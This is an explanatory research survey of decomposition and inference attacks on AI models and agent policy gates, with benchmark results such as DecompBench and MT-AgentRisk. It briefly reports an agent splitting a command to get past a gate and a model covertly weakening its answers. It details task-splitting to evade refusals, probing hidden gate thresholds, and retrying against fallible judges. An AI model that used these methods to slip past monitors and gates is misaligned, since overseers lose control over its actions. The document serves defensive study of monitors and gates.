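An owner can't put every pair of payroll totals into a class of competitors, because there are far too many pairs. Query auditing instead checks for dangerous combinations as the questions arrive. The auditor records every question it has answered and refuses a new one if the answers together would determine somebody's pay. For totals, each answer is an equation with the salaries as unknowns, and the auditor checks whether the equations determine any single salary. After giving the total for 12 staff, it would refuse the total for 11 of them. It decides from the questions alone, so a refusal reveals nothing about the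 salaries.

But auditing makes a database less useful over time. If a department reports its total pay every month and one person leaves in February, subtracting February's total from January's would reveal that person's salary, assuming nobody else's pay has changed, so the auditor would have to refuse a routine report. It also has to treat everyone who might share answers as one questioner. Otherwise, one colleague can ask for the total pay of 12 people and another for the total of 11 of them, and the difference is the remaining person's salary. And the auditor can't know what the questioner learned elsewhere. In a group of five, someone who knows four of the salaries can work out the fifth from a single permitted total.

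### A budget for answers

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork proposed in 2006, gives up exact answers. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, describe it as a response to attacks that combine several releases of data. The database adds random noise to its answers so that no single person's record makes much difference to them. Formally, take two databases D and D′ that are identical except that one contains an extra person. A method of answering is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

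Pr[answer from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[answer from D′ is in S],

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. If ε is small, the two probabilities are nearly equal, and an answer says very little about whether the extra person is there or what they earn.

The guarantee weakens predictably with each answer, because the values of ε add. Each answer can multiply the ratio between the two probabilities by at most e^ε, so two answers can multiply it by at most e^ε × e^ε, or e^(2ε). An owner can therefore fix a total budget, subtract the ε of each answer, and stop answering when the budget runs out. Repeated questions have to count too, because a questioner could average away the noise by asking the same thing many times.

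How much this protection reduces accuracy depends on how many people the database covers. A common method adds noise with a typical size equal to the largest possible salary divided by ε. If nobody earns more than 200,000 and ε is 1, each total is typically wrong by about 200,000. That hides the engineer's 90,000 very well but makes a department's total of 1,040,000 nearly useless. For a payroll of 10,000 people, the same error would hardly matter. If the owner spreads a budget of 1 evenly over ten questions, each gets an ε of 0.1 and its error grows to about 2 million.

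The bound holds whatever the questioner already knows, so the owner, unlike an auditor, doesn't have to guess what that is. But the budget still has to cover all of an agent's sessions and everyone who might pool their answers.

### Forbidding the purpose

US law takes a different approach to splitting. Banks have to report large cash transactions to the government, and customers can avoid a report by dividing their money into smaller deposits. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, gives the example of someone who deposits $9,900 on each of several days to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. The bank doesn't have to add up deposits from different business days for this report, so it doesn't have to file one.

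In 1986, Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the reports. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bans structuring a transaction "for the purpose of evading" them, with a penalty of up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The regulation quoted by the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, covers cash "in any amount", at one or more banks and on one or more days, so there is no threshold for a customer to stay below. Congress could instead have made banks keep a running total over a longer period, much as a gate can for an agent's transfers, but a customer who knew the period and the limit could still have stayed just below the limit.

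The purpose of structuring is hard to prove. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors also had to show that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*, Congress responded by removing that requirement the same year, so it is now enough to prove that the defendant meant to evade the reports.

A shopkeeper who takes in $9,900 a day and banks it every evening makes the same deposits as the customer in FinCEN's example, but has done nothing wrong. A court can tell them apart because it has witnesses, documents and months to decide. A gate has to decide before the next action, usually from the actions alone. It could use a judge to infer the purpose from the agent's conversation, but the judge would miss some cases. A ban based on purpose would also miss some of the splitting that worries owners.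 For example, Taneja and Weber's agent split its command only to finish an installation.

### Pieces from a language model

Companies that offer language models filter the model's answers one at a time, but a user can combine them. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) call this a mosaic prompt in *LLM Censorship*. In their main example, a user who wants a malicious program asks for each of its functions in a separate conversation. The filter allows each function because it has legitimate uses, and the user then assembles the program. The paper notes that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his laws of robotics, in which several robots each perform an innocent-looking step and together poison someone.

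In symbols, the forbidden text is w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where each of the pieces e₁ to eₙ is permitted and S is the structure that joins them. An output filter checks whether each piece is permitted, but it never checks w because the model never produces w.

In the paper's extreme case, a filter allows only two different outputs. One can stand for 0 and the other for 1, so a capable model could spell out any forbidden text one bit at a time over many conversations. An output filter can therefore block all forbidden text only if it allows just one output. The argument depends on the model encoding the text reliably and on nothing stopping the user from asking it to.

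Two further results limit filters that try to judge meaning. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can always determine from a program's text whether its behaviour is acceptable. And if a user might know a secret code, any harmless-looking output could be a coded version of a forbidden one, so a filter that must account for every possible code has to permit everything or nothing.

Mosaic prompts require more of the user than the formula suggests, because the user has to know S, and that is sometimes the hardest part. For example, every forbidden text consists of letters, but a model that supplies letters doesn't help, since the user would already need to know the text to put them in order. Glukhov and colleagues concede this and say that the practical risk has to be assessed case by case. Their result shows that checking outputs separately can't guarantee safety, but it doesn't measure how much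 a particular user gains from the pieces.

### Measuring the leak

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* proposes a way to measure that gain. Its attacker doesn't need the model to produce any forbidden text, only to become more confident of the right answer to a forbidden question. If p is the attacker's probability for the right answer beforehand and p′ the probability afterwards, the leakage is

p′ × log(p′ / p).

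The logarithm measures how much the probability has grown, and multiplying by p′ gives more weight to attackers who end up nearly certain. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 and going from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold increases, but with natural logarithms the first counts as about 1.98 and the second as about 0.02. This makes sense because the second attacker still knows almost nothing.

The paper tested this with multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry, using only those that a safety filter had flagged. A small model split each question into harmless-looking ones, sent them to a larger model behind the filter and combined the replies. For comparison, the small model also used PAIR, a method that keeps rewording a request until the larger model complies. With Mistral 7B as the attacking model, splitting leaked 0.95 on average in biology, against 0.43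 for PAIR. It also set off the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack against 1.15, with about six exchanges in a typical attack. Splitting leaked more than PAIR in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

A company could respond with something like a privacy budget. Glukhov and colleagues proved that if each answer leaks at most ε on average, *k* answers leak at most *k*ε, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. That term disappears if, for example, the model always gives the same answer to the same question. To keep each answer within ε, their defence sometimes returns an empty reply, and it does so more often when the possible leak is worse.

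This defence can make the model much less useful to honest users. Say the most revealing single answer leaks 1 unit, and the company wants to leak no more than 0.5 over 100 questions. Even without the extra term, each answer may leak only 0.005 on average, so the model would reply to one question in 200. Honest users lose the same share of replies as attackers. More generally, the paper proves that no defence that keeps within ε can be very useful to someone whose honest question overlaps heavily with the forbidden one.

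The privacy budget protects everybody's record in the same way, whereas this bound requires the company to list which questions are forbidden and what attackers might already believe. Both are hard to list for dangerous knowledge. The bound also covers only a fixed number of questions, so the company has to recognise when one attacker is using several accounts.

### Combining several models

A company that records every question sent to its model might still never see the harmful part of a task. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an attacker who has a strong model that refuses malicious requests and a weaker one that complies but isn't very capable. The attacker gives the difficult, harmless part of a task to the strong model and the easy, malicious part to the weak one.

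One experiment tested whether models could produce working code with a deliberate security flaw, across 300 combinations of task and flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded because it nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B succeeded 2% of the time in a single attempt and 3% when it split the task and did both parts itself. Together the two models reached 43%, so most of the gain came from combining models rather than from splitting the task. The gain was smaller when the weak model was already fairly good at the task. Mixtral 8x7B went from 25% alone to 31% with Opus. GPT-4 graded the code, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain, but grading errors probably don't explain the jump from 3% to 43%.

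A person had worked out that division of labour in advance. In a second experiment, on hacking scripts, Jones and colleagues had the weak model work it out. The weak model invented three related but harmless tasks, passed them to the strong model and used the solutions as examples when it attempted the real task. The best pair succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 11% for the best single model in a single attempt. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and success generally rose with the quality of either model, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models could do together.

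The paper assumes an attacker who couldn't produce the harmful output unaided and who can use the weak model without supervision. Making the strong model better at refusing would not help against this attacker, because the strong model receives only harmless requests. Reviewing the strong model's whole history might not help either, since that history doesn't include the malicious step. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) has since turned the idea into a set of test tasks for agents.

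These attackers can take the pieces away and use them as they like, but an agent behind a gate usually has to make another tool call, such as sending an email, to share the engineer's salary after working it out. If the gate covers that call, it can still stop the leak, but it would have to recognise 90,000 as somebody's salary even though no tool ever returned that number. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues point out that a tool such as an email service, rather than the agent, might assemble several permitted outputs into a forbidden result.

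## What an agent learns from reading the rules or being refused

The auditor in the payroll example could refuse a question without giving anything away, because it decided from the questions alone. Many gates also use data that the agent isn't allowed to see. When one of these gates refuses an action, the agent can sometimes work out from the refusal what the data must look like. It also learns something about the rules, and it can usually try again.

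### Refusals that reveal data

Suppose a company's agent may ask for the largest bonus in any group of employees, but an auditor refuses any question whose answer would reveal what a particular person received. The agent asks for the largest of three employees' bonuses and gets 9,000. It then asks for the largest of the first two. If the answer is also 9,000, the auditor gives it, because the agent won't know which of the two received that amount. If the answer is lower, the auditor refuses, because the agent could work out that the third employee received the 9,000. But the auditor refuses only in that case, so the refusal also reveals the third employee's bonus.

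Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim studied how refusals can reveal protected data in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, include an example from Nissim in which one refusal reveals a whole database. A user knows that three secret numbers add up to 15, and the auditor refuses to give the largest. The largest must be at least 5. If it were more than 5, giving it would not reveal the value of any particular number, so the auditor would have had no reason to refuse. The largest is therefore 5, which means all three numbers are 5.

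A refusal can also reveal a secret when combined with a later answer. In another of Nissim's examples, the secret values lie between 0 and 100, and nobody may learn any of them to within 1. The auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two values, so both must be at the very bottom of the range or both at the very top. It then gives the sum of the second and third as 50. The second value can't be 99 or more, so the first two lie between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50. The auditor made this mistake because it took account of its past answers but ignored its refusal. *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases* (Deng, 2010) found that refusals can leak information in the same way when a database releases whole tables of records with the details made less precise.

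A policy layer can have this problem too. Suppose a gate limits payments to each supplier to 5,000 a day, and its total includes payments the accounts department makes by hand. The agent sends a supplier 900, then tries to send another 900, and the gate refuses because the day's total would exceed the limit. The refusal reveals that the accounts department has paid this supplier more than 3,200 today, although the agent has no access to the department's records.

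Outsiders may learn about private data from a policy gate's decisions even if they never see a refusal. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an email agent whose user, Alice, approves the exact text of each reply. In an email, an attacker tells the agent to send a piece of Alice's private data instead. If the data differs from the approved reply, the gate refuses the call and the agent then sends the reply as planned. If the two are identical, the gate allows the call, and the same message goes out one step earlier. The attacker receives the same text in both cases, but can tell from the timing whether the private data matches the reply.

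### Refusing without giving anything away

As a remedy, Kenthapadi and colleagues proposed making every refusal predictable. An auditor is simulatable if someone who has seen only the questions so far and the answers already given could predict whether it will refuse the next question. Such an auditor decides without using the true answer. It checks every answer consistent with what the asker already knows, and refuses if any of them would reveal a protected value.

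In the bonus example, the auditor would always refuse the second question, because the largest of the first two bonuses might be below 9,000. The agent would then learn nothing about the third employee from the refusal. But the auditor would also refuse when an answer would be harmless. If each of the three employees is equally likely to have the top bonus, this would happen two times in three, because an answer would reveal the third employee's bonus only if it were the top one.

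Suppose the database holds yes-or-no facts, such as whether each employee has a criminal record, and the agent asks how many people in a group have one. The answer could always be "all of them", which would reveal everyone's record. An auditor that must rule out every possible disclosure without looking at the data would therefore have to refuse every question of this kind. Shmatikov cites yes-or-no data as a reason for an auditor to look at the actual values, but doing so is what makes refusals leak information. The database owner can avoid both problems by accepting a small chance of disclosure, which seems reasonable for a group of a thousand people but much less so for a group of two.

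*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) instead proposes working out what each refusal reveals and accounting for it when judging later questions. In the example with values from 0 to 100, this method would have shown that the sum of the second and third values was no longer safe to release.

Many gates on actions are already simulatable. If a gate decides only from the proposed call, the agent's own earlier actions and a rule the agent can read, the agent learns nothing from a refusal that it couldn't have worked out itself. A limit on the running total of the agent's own transfers meets this condition, but not if the total also includes the accounts department's payments.

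Dongol analyses another defence that keeps private data out of the decision to refuse a call. As soon as the agent reads untrusted content, a gate withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could use to send data out. This also stops the agent from answering an email after reading it. A gate that refused everything would pass Dongol's security test, so an owner has to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

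### Finding out where a rule applies

Refusals can reveal a hidden rule even when they reveal nothing about protected data. If a gate allows a payment of 800 and refuses one of 1,200, the limit is between them. Each further answer can halve the range, so ten answers are enough to find any whole-number limit up to 1,000, and twenty are enough for one up to a million.

Most rules depend on more than one number. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), studied an attacker who can send test messages to a spam filter and see only whether it accepts them. The attacker needs to find an acceptable message close to the one they want to send, which doesn't require reconstructing the filter. For filters that add up weighted features of a message and compare the total with a threshold, the number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of features, whereas trying every combination would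 take exponentially many. Keeping such a filter secret therefore only delays a patient attacker.

This result applies only partly to agents. Test messages sent to a spam filter have almost no consequences for the attacker, but a payment that passes the gate moves real money and appears in the accounts. The owner can also see the search as it happens because it produces an unusual number of refusals. Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, which limits how long such a search can last, provided the agent can't reset the count by starting a new session. A judge's boundary is also more irregular than that of a weighted sum, so it is harder to map completely but may have more gaps.

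### Repeated tries

An agent can also get past a fallible judge without learning anything, by making enough attempts. By the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − β)^H, a judge that misses 5% of forbidden actions has a 64% chance of missing at least one of twenty. H counts only forbidden proposals here, but most of an agent's proposals are normally harmless. If each proposal has a probability q of being forbidden, Ray gives the chance as 1 − (1 − qβ)^H, where H counts all proposals. If one proposal in ten is forbidden on average, the chance over twenty proposals falls to just under 10%.

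Both formulas assume that the judge's errors are independent and that its miss rate stays the same from one attempt to the next. A judge will probably block exact repeats of a call it has already blocked, and the assumptions can fail in two other ways:

- If the agent uses the reasons for each refusal to improve its next attempt, later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first, and the formula underestimates the risk.
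- If the judge has a blind spot, it may miss every action of one kind and catch all the others. An agent that keeps to one kind of action gains nothing from repetition, but one that tries several kinds will eventually find the gap.

The Gray Swan figures for planted instructions offer a rough comparison, although they measure the model's own resistance rather than a gate's. A success rate of 0.1% per attempt would give about 10% over a hundred independent attempts, well above the reported 5 to 6%. The 0.1% is rounded, so this isn't strong evidence against independence, but the attackers' adaptation clearly didn't raise their success rate far above what independent attempts would give.

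An owner who doesn't trust the independence assumption can use a simpler bound. If the judge's miss rate at each step is at most β, the chance of at least one miss is at most H × β, however the errors are related. For twenty forbidden proposals, a miss rate of at most 0.25% at each step keeps that chance at or below 5%.

Ray uses this bound to choose a judge's threshold from examples of forbidden actions. For a single action, the method needs at least 19 examples to meet a target of 5% and at least 399 to meet a target of 0.25%. With fewer, the only threshold it can certify is one that blocks everything. Ray's own tests had 35 attack descriptions and used half of them at a time to set the threshold. That was too few for the 5% target, so the method's threshold for all 23 judges blocked everything.

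Even with enough examples, the guarantee holds only if the forbidden actions the agent proposes in deployment resemble those in the sample. An agent that rewords its requests after each refusal will gradually make them less like the sample, until the guarantee no longer holds.

### How blocking changes what the agent does

Ray also tested what happens when an agent carries on after a block. The agent ran on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and did tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark covering banking, Slack, travel and office work. Each run included an attacker's instructions hidden in material the agent would read. A judge scored every tool call before it ran, and a gate dropped calls that scored above a threshold. There were 949 runs without a gate and 949 with each of two gates.

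| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Lighter | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The strict gate stopped nearly all the attacks, but only by blocking more than three quarters of what the agent tried to do. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the strict gate blocked 85% of calls and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant overall. The two gates used different models as well as different thresholds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strictness.

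These totals don't show how many individual outcomes changed in each direction. Ray reran the 389 combinations of task and attack in banking, Slack and travel, and compared the outcome of each with and without a gate. The strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with the gate in place. With the lighter gate, 29 attacks no longer succeeded, but 22 others succeeded that had failed without it. According to Ray, blocking one action can lead the agent to take a different path where another attack works.

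Ray takes the new attacks as proof that blocking changes the agent's later behaviour. That is probably true of some of them, but the runs were not fully repeatable. Without any gate, 45 attacks succeeded in the first set of runs and 38 in the rerun of the same combinations. In the travel tasks the lighter gate blocked nothing, yet nine attacks succeeded instead of eight. Some of the 22 new attacks would presumably have appeared if Ray had run the ungated agent twice, and comparing two such runs would show how many.

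The experiment also provides little evidence about agents that deliberately look for a way around a block. An attacker supplied the forbidden goals, and the agent was weak, completing only a quarter of its tasks. A stronger agent might recover from a block more often, whether it was finishing its legitimate task or following the attacker's instructions.

### Why a test without a gate isn't enough

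Ray proved that recording an agent's behaviour without a gate and measuring a judge's accuracy on the recorded actions is not enough, in general, to calculate how well the agent and judge would work together. The proof uses two systems that behave identically until something blocks them.

Two hypothetical agents each try to email a confidential file in one task out of five. When blocked, one agent gives up and does nothing else that is forbidden. The other makes a new proposal, which is forbidden half the time. Recordings made without a gate are the same for both agents because they contain no blocks for the agents to react to. Such recordings therefore can't be used to tell the agents apart, however many tasks they cover.

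The difference affects how many harmless proposals the gate has to block. Suppose the judge can't tell good proposals from bad, and the owner won't accept any violations. The gate then has to block each agent's first proposal, which is harmless in four tasks out of five, so it makes an average of 0.8 wrongful blocks per task. It doesn't need to block anything more from the agent that drops the matter, but it also has to block the other agent's second proposal, which raises the average for that agent to 1.3.

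A gate's refusals can also inform its later decisions. In an example Ray worked out with invented numbers, an agent makes a second proposal after a block, and the judge always gives that proposal the same score. The second proposal is forbidden 60% of the time if the blocked one looked dangerous, and 2% of the time if it looked harmless. A gate that stores the first score can therefore treat the two cases differently. With the risk of a violation limited to 5%, the best gate of this kind makes 0.55 wrongful blocks per task, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and step number, and 1.14 for one with a single fixed threshold.

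Formal proofs about agents often leave out how an agent reacts to reading the rules or being refused. Dongol's guarantee for the gate that withdraws tools assumes that the model follows planted instructions on a schedule fixed in advance. The proof doesn't cover a model that chooses its actions based on the gate's responses, which Dongol leaves to future work.

### Open and hidden rules

Security engineers have long advised against relying on secret rules. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed open design among their principles for secure systems. A mechanism should still work when attackers know how it is built, and the only secrets should be things like passwords, which are easier to protect and replace.

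The daily payment limit satisfies this principle because it holds even against an agent that knows it. A judge is a harder case, because an agent that knows what the judge looks for can word its requests accordingly. When Ray calculates how far an attack could weaken a guarantee, Ray assumes the attacker knows the judge's scoring method and threshold. This is sensible even if the owner keeps them secret, since refusals will gradually reveal something about both.

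Rules that agents can read help those with honest tasks. An agent that knows it needs approval for payments above 1,000 can ask at the start instead of discovering the limit halfway through. It can also tell a refusal from an ordinary error more easily. If knowing the rules reduces the number of forbidden proposals from twenty to two, a judge with a 5% miss rate has about a 10% chance of missing at least one, down from 64%. How much this helps depends on how reliably agents follow rules they have read.

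Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a hidden safeguard. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model gave deliberately weaker answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI systems, without telling the user. Restricted requests about cybersecurity and biology went to a less powerful model, and the user was notified. Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It had disclosed the policy in a 319-page safety document, so users could find out that the rule existed but not whether it had been applied to them.

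Researchers and developers objected strongly, and Anthropic announced within days that it would make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's apology to WIRED for making "the wrong tradeoff" and a longer post from its developer account. Anthropic wrote in the post that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", which takes time. A hidden safeguard could target requests more narrowly, so Anthropic could release it sooner and with very few false positives. The company also told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version.

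This explanation fits the theory of boundary-finding. Users who can see every refusal can look for requests just outside the safeguard's reach, so the safeguard needs a wider margin and catches more harmless requests. When the safeguard is hidden and users see only a somewhat weaker answer, they can't easily tell which side of the boundary they are on. However, Anthropic published no measurements of how much harder the hidden version was to probe, and the safeguard filtered requests to a model, not an agent's actions.

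The objections apply to agents as well, including the complaint that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't. If a policy layer silently drops an agent's email, the agent may tell its user that the email was sent and base the rest of its work on that mistake. This affects an honest agent most, because it has no reason to check whether the layer really sent the email.

An owner can have the gate report that it refused a call and which rule applied, without revealing the judge's score or threshold. A message like "this recipient is not on the approved list" helps an honest agent correct its mistake. The message should also leave out protected data, because a refusal like "this file contains the new engineer's salary" tells the agent something it may not have known. The full details can go into a log that only the owner can read.

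Experiments are needed to show how much an agent's behaviour depends on such wording. Ray's runs varied the gate but not what the agent knew about it. A direct test would put the same agent behind the same gate and change only whether it can read the rules and how much each refusal explains. It would also need repeated runs under identical conditions to separate the effect of the wording from the agent's ordinary variation. Ray recommends that anyone who evaluates a gate at least report whether the agent can see that a call has been blocked.

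## Experiments in which an attacker splits the task

The attacker in Ray's experiment planted instructions and left the agent to carry them out. Other researchers have tested an attacker who divides a harmful task into steps and gives them to the agent one at a time. Each step looks like ordinary work, and the agent may never learn what the steps are for.

### DecompBench

Kothamasu and colleagues built the DecompBench benchmark to test this kind of attack. It has 253 harmful tasks set in an office with working software, including a database, a code repository and a file store. Audit tampering and financial crime make up nearly half of the tasks. The other six categories are data theft, sabotage, harassment, unauthorised access, social engineering and attacks on software code. The average task involves between two and three of the office's services, and some involve seven.

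Earlier benchmarks mostly split existing harmful tasks into pieces, which can leave a piece that is obviously harmful. Kothamasu and colleagues instead started from the pieces, listing 335 ordinary actions an agent could take in the office, such as querying a database or posting a message. They also wrote 101 attack outlines by hand, each showing which steps depend on which. A program filled in the outlines with actions from the list, and GPT-4o turned the results into written requests.

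GPT-4o then split each request into subtasks, six on average, given only the harmful task and the layout of the office. To check that the subtasks looked harmless, the researchers showed all 1,522 of them, one at a time, to three guard models, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The guard models labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of them harmless. With a flag rate of about 3% and six subtasks per task, about one task in six would contain at least one flagged subtask if the flags fell at random. These flags would help an owner only if the guard models flagged honest requests much less often.

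Seven agents attempted every task both as a single request and as a series of subtasks given in order. In the second case, the researchers cleared the conversation after each subtask to imitate an attacker who uses a different account every time, so the agent could build on earlier subtasks only through the files and records it had already changed. An attack succeeded if the office's final state passed every check, such as whether a certain row was in the database. A task counted as refused if the agent declined any part of it.

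| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Succeeded, whole | Succeeded, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

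Six of the agents refused nearly all the tasks when given them whole, but completed about half or more of the same tasks when given them in pieces. The exception is Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model that refused few tasks even when they were whole. Its results suggest that splitting also makes the work easier. Of the tasks it didn't refuse, it completed about 21% when they were whole and 33% when they were split.

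An attacker still needs a capable agent. The researchers gave the undivided tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, that someone had altered to stop it from refusing requests. It completed none of the tasks, although it never refused.

### Why split attacks failed

Refusals explain only 3% to 32% of failed split attacks, depending on the agent. In the rest, the agent tried to do the work but sent malformed commands, wrote the wrong values or lost track of a file from an earlier subtask. In 57% of GPT-5-mini's failures of this kind, the first mistake came in the last third of the sequence, when much of the attack was already done. Claude Opus 5 completed 42.7% of the split tasks but passed 61.9% of the individual checks, so an attack that counts as a failure can still do damage.

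GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 succeeded less often than the smaller models GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the transcripts, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking. Refusals probably explain part of the difference too. GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate on the split tasks was 11 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, and its success rate was 20 points lower. For Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5, the differences were 8 and 25 points. Even if every extra refusal prevented a success, refusals would account for only about half of the first gap in success rates and a third of the second. The researchers ran the larger models only once, but the smaller models' success rates varied by only about two points between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

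An owner can't treat clumsiness as a safeguard. The same mistakes spoil honest work, so developers have every reason to remove them.

### Splitting within one conversation

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that keep their history between subtasks. Without that history, an agent has little chance of noticing a pattern. The paper's benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, turns 365 harmful tasks from earlier collections into conversations of about three requests each. Across six models, the attack success rate was on average 16 percentage points higher than when the same tasks were given as single requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest increase, rising 27 points to a 72% attack success rate.

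Only 30.4% of these conversations split the task in the sense used here. The others leave the harmful action in one piece and make it harder to recognise. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the two kinds worked about equally well, with success rates of 69% and 73%, so the main result doesn't seem to depend on the proportion of each.

Splitting a task well doesn't take an expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the conversations in MT-AgentRisk, including those that later succeeded as attacks on the same model. On a sample of 100 tasks, its splitting raised the attack success rate from 44% to 88%. Four experienced red-teamers, people who test systems by attacking them, split another 100 tasks by hand and raised the rate from 39% to 93%.

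The agent in these conversations could see every earlier request and still complied. Li and colleagues then added a guard, a second model that read the whole run so far at each step and checked it against a safety policy. On 100 tasks, attack success fell from 88% to 16%. The agent and the guard were both Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the improvement came from using the same model in a different role. LlamaFirewall, an existing product that screens prompts and code execution, lowered attack success by only 3 percentage points.

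Li and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the guard, and a guard that blocked everything would have scored even better. Their own defence, ToolShield, has the agent try out each new tool in a sandbox beforehand and write safety notes, which are added to its prompt. With ToolShield, attack success fell to 15%, and the agent refused none of 170 harmless tasks. Using the notes and the guard together reduced attack success to 7%.

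Like any rule in a prompt, ToolShield works better with some models than others. For Gemini 3 Flash, it cut attack success only from 81% to 57%. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar average drop across six models, from 84% to 55%. The paper also proposes DART, a defence that intervenes only when a run starts to drift towards harm. DART cut attack success to 25%, but scored lower than ToolShield on useful work (85% against 91%).

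### Recognising the pieces

A filter has to tell the pieces of a harmful task from the pieces of a legitimate one, so a test needs both. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) includes both, in the form of questions rather than actions. The attacker combines a weak, compliant model with a strong, cautious one, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The main test is 50 difficult multiple-choice biology questions that weak models get wrong and a safety-trained model refuses.

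GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when the attacker asked them directly. Four jailbreaking methods, which try to stop a model from refusing, reached 18.7% at best. Splitting the questions reached 45.3%, or 50.6% after the researchers trained the weak model to split them better. Against o3-mini, which answered 77.7% correctly when asked directly, splitting added only about four points. Splitting therefore helps most against models that refuse most. As Jones and colleagues also found, it helps less when the attacker's own model is good. Qwen3-235B, used as the attacker's model, scored 73% on its own, and adding GPT-5 made no difference.

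To test detection, Brown and colleagues also split permitted biology questions in the same way. They measured each filter by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful item higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the pieces of split questions. After training on a fifth of the data, it scored 0.89 on the jailbreak prompts and 0.76 on the pieces. This training favours the defender, who rarely has examples of the exact attack in advance.

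The researchers then judged users instead of single prompts. A monitor that reads only a user's latest prompts can miss an attacker who asks many harmless questions between the suspicious ones. Their monitor therefore kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each user's history and judged them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller Llama Guard.

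An AUC doesn't measure how many honest users a monitor would flag. Brown and colleagues come closest to measuring this, at a catch rate of 90%. When one in a hundred of an attacker's prompts was harmful, 98.5% of the flags were wrong if the filter judged prompts separately, and 87% were wrong if it used the stored history. The paper calls these figures false-positive rates, but a false-positive rate is the share of honest users who get flagged, and calculating it from these figures also requires knowing how common attackers are. An owner could hardly block users automatically when about seven in eight of the monitor's flags are wrong.

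### Monitors that read the steps in order

Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, proposed a monitor that considers all the subtasks so far whenever a new one arrives. With a carefully written prompt, a small, cheap model used as the monitor reached what they call a defence success rate of 93%. It did better than o3-mini in the same role, at 90% lower cost and with half the delay. The group had already found, in *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, that splitting tasks could cut GPT-4o's refusals from 50% to 10%.

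A success rate like this means little without a false-alarm rate beside it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, supplied one by rerunning the prompts of Chen and colleagues alongside other monitors. They took 582 harmful and 583 harmless split tasks from the same group's data, and had Gemma 4, an open model from Google, write the agent's replies and the tools' output. They also prepared conversations in which a tool result contains planted instructions, some where the agent obeys them and some where it doesn't. Each monitor could flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. These are the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor:

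| What the monitor judges | Split tasks caught | Caught in the harm window | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% |
| The purpose of the whole conversation | 95.6% | 16.6% | Over the limit |
| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% |
| Suspicious quotes picked out of the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% |
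| User requests and tool output (simplest prompt from Chen and colleagues) | 94.4% | 13.6% | Over the limit |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 94.9% | 26.1% | 22.0% |

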